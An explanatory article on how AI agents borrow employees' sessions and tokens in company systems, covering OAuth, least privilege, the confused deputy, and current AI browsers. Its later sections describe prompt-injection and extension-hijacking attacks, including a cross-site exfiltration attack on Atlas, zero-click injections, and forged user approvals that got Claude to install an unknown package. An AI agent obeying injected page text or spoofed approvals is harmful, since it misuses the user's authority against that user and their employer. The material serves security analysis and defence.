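# AI agents as non-human accounts in company systems: standing access and task-scoped permissions

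## Accounts, sessions and permissions inside a company

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as clicks or calls to other programs, to reach a goal someone has given it. Company systems such as the mail server or the finance system admit only known users, so an agent needs access to act in them. It usually gets this access in one of two ways. An AI browser in agent mode clicks, types and submits on an employee's behalf, using sessions the employee has already opened. Other agents have their own account, key or token.

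An AI agent relies on account and permission systems that companies set up for people and ordinary programs, long before language models could operate a web page. An accounts clerk might ask an agent to find three overdue invoices in the finance system and email the list to the controller, the manager in charge of the company's accounting. How much else the agent could do along the way depends on how the company's systems recognise a user and what they then allow that user to do.

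### Signing in

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, makes much the same distinction and defines authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. In the tutorial, a principal is the entity that receives permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability. A clerk who signs in to the finance system has been authenticated, but still needs authorization to approve a $50,000 payment.

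The clerk signs in with a password and a second factor, typically a code from a phone. The web's basic protocol treats each request separately, so the clerk would otherwise have to sign in again at every click. To avoid this, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text to keep and send back, which maintains the signed-in state, called a session. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) gives a minimal example: the server sends the browser a session identifier named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42, and the browser attaches the same string to its later requests to that site. The finance system looks up the string, finds the clerk's name beside it, and serves the page.

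NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, recommends sessions over constant password prompts because people find ways around the prompts. Two timers limit each session. One ends it a fixed period after sign-in. The other ends it after a period without activity, and any activity resets that timer. When a session ends, people must sign in again to confirm that they are still there.

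The session cookie doesn't show that the clerk is the one acting. It stands in for both the password and the second factor, and the finance system will ordinarily accept it from any software that presents it, whether the clerk is clicking, an agent is controlling the clerk's browser, or a thief has copied the cookie to another machine. Newer designs also require the browser to prove that it holds a cryptographic key, which protects against the thief but doesn't affect an agent working inside the clerk's own browser.

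Sessions also accumulate. Many companies use single sign-on, where one identity service confirms the employee's identity to all the other systems, but NIST points out that the session at the identity service and the session at each application end independently. When the clerk signs out of the finance system, the mail session stays open. The clerk may soon be signed back in to the finance system too, since the identity service can confirm the clerk's identity again without asking for the password. By mid-morning the clerk's browser has live sessions with most of the systems the clerk uses.

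The same-origin policy keeps those sites apart inside one browser by stopping scripts from one site from reading the content of another. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the HTML standard, gives the example of a bank's site that tries to examine a charity's page and gets a security error. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, one site may generally send information to another but may not receive information from it.

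### The OAuth consent flow

Cookies work less well for a separate application than for a person at a browser. An agent might, for example, run on a vendor's servers and need the clerk's invoices at six in the morning. The old solution was to give the application the clerk's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form. It gained far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit that access to part of the data or to a period of time. The user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too.

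OAuth is the common standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account at another without sharing the password. It involves four parties. In the invoice errand, the clerk is the "resource owner", the agent's application is the "client", and the finance system is the "resource server" that holds the data. The "authorization server", which can be the company's identity service, signs the clerk in and issues credentials to the application. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that would replace the 2012 standard, describes the exchange between them, which runs as follows for the clerk's agent.

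1. The application sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server with a request that identifies the application and names the permissions it wants, for instance "invoices.read".
2. The authorization server signs the clerk in. The application never sees the password or the second factor.
3. The server shows a consent page with the application's name and the permissions, and the clerk approves.
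4. The server sends the browser back to the application with an authorization code, a temporary credential whose only use is the next step.
5. The application presents the code directly to the authorization server, along with its own credentials if it has any, and receives an access token. It often receives a refresh token as well.
6. The application attaches the access token to each request it makes to the finance system, which validates the token and answers if the token covers the request.

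Using a code lets the access token travel directly between servers instead of through the clerk's browser, where other software might pick it up.

The permission in the first step is a scope, a label on the grant that names the kinds of action it allows. OAuth defines no scopes, so each authorization server creates its own, and an application can't request anything narrower than those. The server may also grant less than the application requested, but it must then report what it granted. A typical example is a read-only scope such as "invoices.read", which would let the agent fetch invoices but not change them. It generally covers every invoice the clerk can see, because a scope applies to a kind of action rather than a particular one.

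The access token is short-lived, so a leaked one soon becomes useless. It is usually a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it. When it expires, the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, without anyone having to approve this on a consent page. The server sets how long these renewals can continue. Hardt and colleagues mention one possible arrangement in which the refresh token's expiry moves forward as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days. An agent that runs every morning would keep such a token valid until somebody revoked it.

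Access can last a long time even when each token is short-lived, and the clerk who approved it may forget about it within weeks. NIST warns that access and refresh tokens may remain valid long after the session has ended and the user has left, and it forbids sites from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

### Accounts that belong to software

Some programs access company systems without acting on behalf of a user. A nightly job that copies paid invoices into the general ledger normally runs under a service account, which has a name and permissions like an employee's account but is used by a program. An API key is simpler. It is a long string that a system gives to a program, which includes it in requests to the system's programming interface. OAuth provides the client credentials grant, in which an application authenticates as itself and receives a token for data that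 it controls or that someone has arranged in advance for it to access.

The industry calls these non-human identities. The term covers any account, key or token that software, rather than a person, uses to gain access to a system. It includes the OAuth tokens in the clerk's case because the application holds and presents them, even though the clerk gave consent. In each case nobody is there at the moment of use to answer a second-factor prompt, so the receiving system has to rely mostly on possession of the secret. With a fixed API key, it relies on possession alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program that sends the same key.

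Companies have long used service accounts, but Surapani and colleagues argue that agents need different treatment. A conventional service account runs a stable program against resources known in advance, whereas an agent chooses its operations while it runs and takes in untrusted material. An administrator can read the code of a ledger job and grant access to only the tables it uses, but an agent with a general brief has no such code to read, so the easy course is to grant it everything it might conceivably need.

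### Least privilege and the confused deputy

That easy course conflicts with one of the oldest rules in computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that limiting a program's permissions limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone investigates a misuse. They presented their design principles more as warnings than as absolute rules, so a system that breaks one deserves a careful review.

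Most companies grant permissions by role rather than by task, because an employee does dozens of tasks in a day and nobody wants to reissue permissions for each one. A clerk's account therefore allows everything clerks in that role do over a year, and the company relies on the clerk to judge which permissions to use and when.

A program with borrowed authority may lack the judgment to use it properly. Hardy's short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, tells a story that Hardy calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were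 in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there and found that it did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No single step was faulty, but a user with no authority over the billing file could make a program that had that authority write to it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence that came with it, and could not indicate which one a particular request relied on. Checking file names would not have solved this, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some people had good reason to send output to that directory. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy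 came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not make it write to the billing file without having a capability for that file too.

An agent with the clerk's permissions is in the same position as the compiler whenever it reads something an outsider wrote. In a prompt injection, someone places text in content the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The text might be on a web page, in an email or in the notes field of an invoice, and whoever put it there needs no account at the company. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to act with the user's authority.

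### How much, and for how long

Permissions vary in scope and duration, and it is easy to fix one while forgetting the other. Hardt included both in 2012, when he described tokens as representing "specific scopes and durations of access". Standing access is permission that stays valid whether or not any task needs it. Task-scoped permission covers only the operations and data that one task needs, and it ends with the task.

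Many cases fall in between. A read-only token that renews itself for a year is narrow but long-lasting, while administrator rights for one hour are brief but very broad. Cutting the hour to five minutes helps little if that is enough time to change a supplier's bank details, and making the token read-only doesn't stop its holder from reading next December's invoices. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the escrow company in a house purchase to illustrate a permission limited in both scope and duration. The contract lets the company make the payments that the purchase calls for, but after closing, the company has no authority to wire more of the buyer's money.

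For the clerk's errand the first dimension looks like this:

| System | What the errand needs | What the clerk's account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Finance system | Search for invoices past their due date; read the customer, amount and date on three of them | Read every invoice and customer record; create, edit and cancel invoices; issue credit notes; change suppliers' bank details; submit payments; export the ledger |
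| Mail and directory | Look up the controller's address; send one message to it | Read and search the whole mailbox; write to anyone inside or outside the company; attach files; delete messages; set up automatic forwarding |
| Shared files, chat, staff portal | Nothing | Open and share team documents; post as the clerk; view payslips and change personal details |

Even the permission in the middle column is a little broader than it seems. The agent has to search to find which three invoices are overdue, so the permission has to cover the search as well as those three records.

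The gap is wider on the second dimension, time. The errand takes a few minutes, but the session in the clerk's browser may last the working day, a refresh token may keep renewing access for months, and the account stays open until the clerk changes jobs and somebody remembers to close it.

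## How an AI browser works with an employee's access

When the clerk gives the invoice errand to an agent in the browser, the agent starts with all the access the clerk's open sessions allow, because the browser holds those sessions. Nobody issues the agent a token or chooses a scope for it. The finance system can't tell the agent from the clerk because the agent acts through the clerk's session.

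### The loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It can't press a button, so an AI browser needs other software to carry out the model's instructions. That software captures the current page as text, an image or both, and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The software performs the action in the browser, waits for the page to change and repeats the process.

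One example is Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude operate Google's browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the browser permissions the extension needs. One lets it read the text of a page, and another, named "debugger", lets it click, type and take screenshots. The extension also gets the screen size so that its clicks land in the right place.

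The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the browser's captures leave the employee's computer. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a US appeals court opinion that describes this arrangement for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. According to the opinion, Comet's Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

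Suppose the clerk has the finance system open in one tab and mail in another, and asks the agent to find the three overdue invoices and email the list to the controller. The first screenshot shows the finance system's home page. The model returns a click on the "Invoices" menu, and the extension performs it. Chrome then requests the invoice page with the session cookie attached, as it would if the clerk had clicked, so the finance system treats the request as the clerk's and returns the page.

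The next screenshot shows the top of a list of 200 invoices. The model filters for past-due items, which leaves three rows, and takes the customer, amount and date from each. It then switches to the mail tab, opens a new message, types the controller's name, accepts the address the mail program suggests, writes out the list and clicks "Send". This might take fifteen turns of the loop, none of which includes the clerk's password.

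An AI browser's screenshots contain more than the task needs. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working is captured in screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. When a controller needs three of 200 invoices, the AI vendor's servers also receive any of the other 197 that were on the screen before the filter took effect.

### An account that nobody created

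Switching on agent mode has much the same effect as if the IT department had created a user called "clerk-assistant", given it the clerk's rights in the finance system, the mail, the shared files and the staff portal, and exempted it from the second factor. Somebody would probably have objected to that account. But agent mode adds no entry to the company directory, the central list of users and their rights, so there is no new account for anyone to object to.

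The agent doesn't have to pass the second factor because it uses the clerk's session cookie, and the clerk typed in the code at half past eight, before the agent began. The inactivity timer doesn't help much either, because the site treats the agent's clicks as ordinary activity, so they can keep resetting the timer while the clerk is at lunch.

The agent can also carry data from one site to another. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because it restricts scripts and the agent isn't a script on either site. The agent reads the amounts displayed on the finance page and types them into the mail page, much as the clerk would. The errand depends on this ability, but text on a web page might be able to provoke the agent into trying to send the customer list to a stranger the same way.

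If the clerk has also signed in to a personal bank or private webmail in the same browser profile, the agent can reach those sessions too, which no account created by the company would include. Claude in Chrome can also run saved tasks daily, weekly, monthly or annually without the clerk starting them. These tasks are like the nightly ledger job, except that they run under the clerk's accounts instead of a service account.

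When something goes wrong, a company can't restrict the agent in the way it would restrict a service account. A well-kept service account has a named owner and its own name in the logs, and an administrator can narrow its role or disable it. The agent in the clerk's browser has no role of its own in the finance system, so an administrator there can't stop it from issuing credit notes without also stopping the clerk. Disabling the clerk's account or ending its sessions locks out the clerk as well as the agent. The company can switch off the extension or restrict the sites it may use, but those controls are in the browser rather than in the finance system.

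The logs have the same weakness. Okta points out that an AI browser's actions look normal to a company system because they carry valid tokens and correct headers. It advises security managers to ask whether their logs can distinguish actions started by a person from those started by an agent. Okta sells identity software for this problem, but its description follows from the loop, since the finance system records the name linked to the cookie. Under Anthropic's guidance, the user is responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including messages sent and data changed. A clerk is therefore responsible if the agent cancels the wrong invoice, and the log records the cancellation under the clerk's name.

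### Whose sessions each product uses

OpenAI's Atlas was a complete browser whose agent mode could use sites where the user was already signed in. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas was to stop working on August 9, 2026. Its functions moved into ChatGPT, which now offers three ways to use the web, each with different access.

The ChatGPT extension for Chrome comes closest to the old Atlas mode. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, written under the product's earlier name, recommends it for tasks that need the user's signed-in state, such as work in Salesforce, Gmail and internal tools. By default, the extension asks before using each new website, and the user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. Chrome's installation prompt is much broader and can include permission to "read and change all your data on all websites". With that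 permission, the extension is technically able to act on any site from the first day, and only OpenAI's software imposes the site-by-site limit. An October 2026 update split the extension's use into two modes, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026). "Chat" reads open tabs, and "Work" clicks, types and sends under the user's accounts.

OpenAI's other two browsers keep their own cookies. One is built into the ChatGPT desktop app and doesn't use the employee's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The other, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the employee shuts the laptop. It starts without any of the employee's existing sign-ins, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. When it reaches a login page, the employee enters the password and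 second factor in a secure form that the model can't read.

That reduces the agent's access at first, but the reduction shrinks with use because the cloud browser keeps each sign-in for later tasks until the site ends the session or the employee clears the cookies. After a month, it may hold sessions with the finance system, the mail and two suppliers' portals, all on a machine that the company doesn't manage.

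Anthropic offers a similar choice. Claude in Chrome works in the employee's own browser with the accounts already signed in there, while a newer browser inside the Claude desktop app has separate storage. However, the newer browser can import cookies from the employee's usual one. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, said that the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chose to include them. Its help page, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, now describes a list in which every site starts out selected. The list labels the sensitive sites and puts them at the top, but an employee who accepts the default selection copies the cookies for every site, including the single sign-on session that opens other systems.

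Claude in Chrome starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude checks its own actions for safety and pauses only when a check raises a concern. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, financial transactions and permanent deletions in every mode, whatever the user has allowed. The company's finance system would still accept a payment from an employee's session, so the prohibition works only as long as the model and its surrounding software comply.

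Google's product is auto browse, the part of Gemini in Chrome that carries out tasks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), written by a product director for Google's business version of Chrome, describes an agent tied to the employee's corporate identity. If the employee isn't allowed to open or export some data, neither is the agent. This still allows the agent up to the employee's full access, which is far more than the invoice errand needs. Chrome therefore confines the agent to sites relevant to the task, and auto browse stops for approval before it submits a payment or sends a mass email. Chrome History also tags pages that the agent opened in the background. An investigator could use those tags to reconstruct what happened, although they are in the browser's records and not the finance system's.

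Okta lists Microsoft Edge's Copilot Mode with Atlas and Comet as browsers that can run workflows and complete transactions with the user's credentials. Okta doesn't describe Copilot Mode's default settings, and its list still includes Atlas, so the list is weak evidence of how Edge works now.

| Product | Sessions it uses | Reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | The employee's own | Signed-in sites, with a prompt before each new one |
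| ChatGPT desktop app's browser | Separate, on the employee's computer | Public pages and sites where the employee signs in again, with a prompt before each new one |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Separate, on a remote computer | The same, and sign-ins carry over to later tasks |
| Claude in Chrome | The employee's own | The open tab, and other signed-in sites after a prompt on first use |
| Claude desktop app's browser | Separate, plus any the employee imports | Public pages and imported or new sign-ins, after a prompt on first use |
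| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | The employee's own | Sites relevant to the task, within the employee's own rights |
| Perplexity Comet | The employee's own | Signed-in accounts, at the user's direction |
| Copilot Mode in Edge | The employee's own, by Okta's account | Not described by Okta |

The makers disagree about whether these products are suitable for the clerk's errand. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among the cloud browser's example tasks, and Berschadski suggests that finance teams let an agent log in to billing platforms and collect invoices. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts with sensitive company data, and recommends a separate browser profile without access to such accounts. A clerk who followed this advice strictly would have little use for the extension in the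 finance system, although Anthropic does sell it to companies.

### Comet in the AI Agent Index

Comet has drawn the most outside scrutiny of these products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, five of which work mainly by operating a browser or a device's screen. It rates autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the agent acts alone while the user watches. Comet was rated at levels 4 to 5, the highest in the index. Staufer and colleagues found no easy way for users to step in or steer Comet while it carried out a request. ChatGPT Agent, the predecessor of today's cloud browser, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout.

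Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but the index found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, no third-party testing and no description of containment beyond the prompt-injection defences. It describes Comet as combining the highest autonomy in the index "with minimal safety disclosure".

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence and ran no tests, so Perplexity may have done evaluations that it never published. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Gaps like Comet's were common. The index had no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and business workflow agents had slightly more empty safety fields than browser agents. The index closed on December 31, 2025, so it doesn't cover anything Perplexity has changed or published since then. A company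 deciding on that date whether to give Comet access to its finance system would still have had almost nothing to rely on except Perplexity's reputation.

### Must Comet identify itself?

According to the index, only seven of the 30 agents published both a stable user-agent string (the label a browser uses to identify itself in each request) and the network addresses they use. Six used labels resembling ordinary Chrome's. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting in court since November 2025 over how agents identify themselves to websites.

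*Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise Comet's Assistant. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Under those terms, identifying the Assistant would not have got it into a customer's account and would have made it easier to block, which helps explain why Perplexity declined.

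Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon says that an application that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision about whether to take part. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared such applications to food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants they order from. Amazon also objected that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers.

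Perplexity responds that the customer is the one shopping. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that the company called Amazon's reading of the law an "alarming expansion" of a statute against breaking and entering. In Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Both companies have money at stake, and neither argument depends on the other side having bad motives.

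The two courts that have ruled so far approached the case differently. On March 9, 2026, the district court temporarily barred Comet from customers' accounts, reasoning that Amazon had not authorized the access and that the customers' permission didn't change this. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on August 4 without deciding whether the access was authorized. It concluded that the customers were the ones accessing Amazon's computers, through their own machines. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as technically correct because users operate the tool.

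The opinion describes the Assistant as unable to operate wholly independently. This is compatible with its top autonomy rating in the index, because Staufer and colleagues measured how much a user can intervene after a task starts, whereas the court considered who starts the task and whose computer makes the request. Under the court's reasoning, the result could be different for a cloud browser, where the vendor's computer makes the request. The law firm ZwillGen likewise reads the ruling as a sign that an agent's technical architecture may matter a great deal.

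The ruling concerned a temporary ban and didn't decide whether Comet must identify itself. ZwillGen notes that the court also left open whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left its decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Comet may keep shopping on Amazon under the August ruling while the case continues in the district court.

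A site can verify that a request came from an AI agent without relying on the user-agent string, which any program can copy. OpenAI's cloud browser signs each request cryptographically, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a site can check the signature against a published key. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT, and the cookie identifies the employee, so a site that checks both can tell that software is acting in that employee's account.

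Amazon's turn to contract law could also matter to companies that don't shop there. Suppliers' portals and business software have their own terms, which the customer company has agreed to. Anthropic already tells users of Claude in Chrome that they are responsible for complying with a site's restrictions on automated access. A clerk who sends an agent into a supplier's portal may therefore unknowingly put the employer in breach of contract.

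## How a web page can misdirect the agent

Suppose a customer replies to an overdue invoice, and the finance system stores the reply in the invoice's notes field. The reply contains a sentence addressed to any software that reads it. When the clerk's agent opens the invoice to copy the amount, it sends the page, including that sentence, to the model. The model has to treat only the clerk's request as an instruction. If it also follows the customer's sentence, the agent does what the customer asked, using the clerk's access. The finance system accepts the agent's clicks because each one arrives with a valid session cookie.

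This is a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. The Tymshare compiler mixed up two authorities, whereas the agent in the clerk's browser has only the clerk's authority but reads text from many people and can lose track of whose instructions it should follow.

### Instructions and page content in one stream

A language model receives the clerk's request and the page as one stream of text and images. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority. The labels make the right response more likely, but a sentence on the page can still influence what the model does next.

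Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, explains that what a piece of content can do in an ordinary browser depends on what it is and where it came from. A link can open another page and a form can submit its fields, but a plain paragraph can do neither, whatever its wording. An agent reduces the page to a screenshot or text, in which a stranger's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are the same kind of thing. A paragraph's wording can therefore lead the agent to send a request that the paragraph couldn't send itself.

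Some older protections fail as a result. Websites strip executable code from what users submit to prevent code injection, but a sentence in plain English passes that filter because it contains no code. Browsers also require a user's click before some sensitive operations and display the site's address for the user to check. When an agent clicks, the click no longer shows that a person wanted the operation, and perhaps nobody checks the address.

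Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats every website as a separate trust zone, alongside the agent's conversation, the vendor's servers and the wider internet. The agent's loop connects all these zones.

Text from outsiders is nearly everywhere. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages, and 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. A finance system has fewer advertisements than a news site, but many of its fields contain text from customers and suppliers, and strangers write much of the clerk's incoming mail.

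Iqbal also collects cases involving products already in use. Hidden instructions in Reddit posts led agents to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers, and crafted links made agents send out email and calendar data. When researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop, it sometimes filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds. This last case was a scam rather than an injection, because Comet was carrying out the user's own request at a fake shop.

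### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington assumed that some injections would succeed and examined what a misled agent could then reach (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They tested seven browsers in late January and early February 2026, running Atlas with and without agent mode, and presented the results at a workshop in April.

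The researchers built small websites about a fictional person named Alice. One page said that Alice liked cats, and an iframe, a second page embedded in the first, said that she liked horses. Sites commonly use iframes for advertisements and payment forms. When the two pages come from different sites, the browser's same-origin policy stops code in one from reading the other. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked, and an agent that mentioned horses had read across the boundary between the two pages.

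| Browser | Reads an embedded page from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Followed a page's instructions in a basic test | Combines past chats across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in auto browse | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |
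| ChatGPT Atlas, without agent mode | No | With permission | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows opened a way around the same-origin policy because they could both read another site's content and type it somewhere else. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this in a working attack on Atlas in agent mode. A user opens the attacker's page, which embeds a page from another site, and asks the agent for a summary. The attacker's page contains instructions for the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and enter the summary in a form. The form submits itself, and the attacker's server receives content that the attacker's own scripts could not have read.

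The researchers also made the attack work in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying for a company because many sensitive sites don't allow other sites to embed them, but plenty of ordinary pages carry embedded advertisements.

In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the same conditions but no injection that worked. They tried only a basic injection, which the models refused, and did not aim to develop better ones. With a successful injection, an attacker could also have made these agents fill in and submit a form on another site in the user's name. Claude for Chrome, the most powerful of them, could run its own JavaScript in any page, including one embedded from another site, and read a password that the page displayed as dots. Atlas in agent mode could read such passwords too.

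Agents also mixed information from different sites when there was no attack. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet about Alice's animals, and it listed seven, gathered from different pages and earlier conversations. A malicious page with a false claim about Alice could have added an eighth. A more serious example they give is a phishing page that imitates the user's bank. The agent might recognise the fraud while the page is open but later repeat its false phone number from memory, having lost track of where the number came from. In an accounts department, the false detail could be a supplier's bank account. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, also found frequent violations of the same-origin policy, both in harmless use and under attack.

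The Washington study is better evidence of what agents can do once misled than of how easily an outsider can mislead them. The demonstration on Atlas used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an attack from start to finish. The other three agents' refusals are also only weak evidence that they resist such attacks. When an agent failed to do something, the researchers repeated the test at least three times in fresh conversations, but an attack that works one time in ten would fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

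Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent what the researchers considered thoughtful responses. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper came out, although a University of Washington article says it declined the report. Microsoft partly funded the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the safer ones. However, so were Brave and Firefox, and anyone can repeat the tests with the published websites.

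According to the university's article, the browsers that gave agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky and also the least capable. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox copied the page's text, excluding any embedded pages, into a fixed request, and the agent saw only that text. Edge is a less clear example, because Copilot seemed unaware of embedded pages but read tabs from different sites without asking. Neither browser's agent could have typed the clerk's email to the controller. In an FAQ published with the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude for Chrome, and the paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now.

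Within months, at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026, the security vendor Zenity demonstrated working injections that could take over the agents in Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge. These include all three browsers in which the Washington researchers had found the conditions for an injection but no working attack. Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and that the victim didn't have to click anything.

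It also includes Edge, whose agent couldn't act on pages in their tests. Microsoft may have given the agent more abilities since then, or Zenity may have attacked a different mode. If a browser is safe only because its agent can do little, it loses that protection when the vendor adds features, and vendors are competing to add them.

### Taking over the agent from an extension

A malicious browser extension can pose as the vendor or the user, so it doesn't have to persuade the model as a web page does. The security company Forever Security demonstrated this in September 2026 with an attack it named BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) relays the company's account.

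In each of the five products that Forever Security attacked, the software that carries out the agent's actions in the browser takes commands from a single trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Extensions can't command this software directly, but many, including ad blockers, have permission to alter web pages. Forever Security's extension used that permission and another common one, for changing the browser's network traffic, to insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands as though it were the vendor.

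The extension could control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Comet it could also read files on the computer and the user's browsing history. In Chrome it couldn't control the agent, but it could read files, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on July 2. The public vulnerability database lists both, with severity scores of 8.8 out of 10 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what appears to be the same Chrome flaw, also fixed in January. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no public entries, and Forever Security's account is the only source for them. Forever Security received bounties for all five findings, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, which suggests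 that the vendors took the reports seriously.

LayerX, another security company, reported a separate flaw in Claude in Chrome that let an extension with no special permissions feed instructions to Claude. LayerX says that Anthropic's fix was partial and that the flaw remained exploitable.

BragJack was a demonstration, and it works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's extension. An extension that can alter every page could do plenty of harm in the clerk's sessions without an agent. The agent adds more risk when it can reach things the extension can't, such as files or programs on the computer.

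In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman, the researcher behind BragJack, describes using an extension in November 2026 to send instructions through Claude Dispatch, a feature that passes work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop app. The app could be on a different computer if both computers used the same Claude account. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, the extension sent reassurance as if from the user and clicked the approval buttons itself. Claude then installed the package, which opened the calculator to prove that it could run code.

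Weizman calls this technique prompt forcing. Anthropic accepted the report and planned to retire Dispatch. But Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same weakness, because they treat a signed-in web session as evidence that the user authorised a command. Training a model to distrust web pages offers little protection against it, because the attacker's instructions arrive through the channel the model is supposed to trust.

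### How often attacks succeed

Developers have put much of their effort into training models to be harder to fool, and the refusals in the Washington tests suggest that this has had some effect. They argue that the work is worth continuing because each fall in the attack success rate means fewer incidents. In a statement that Iqbal quotes, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

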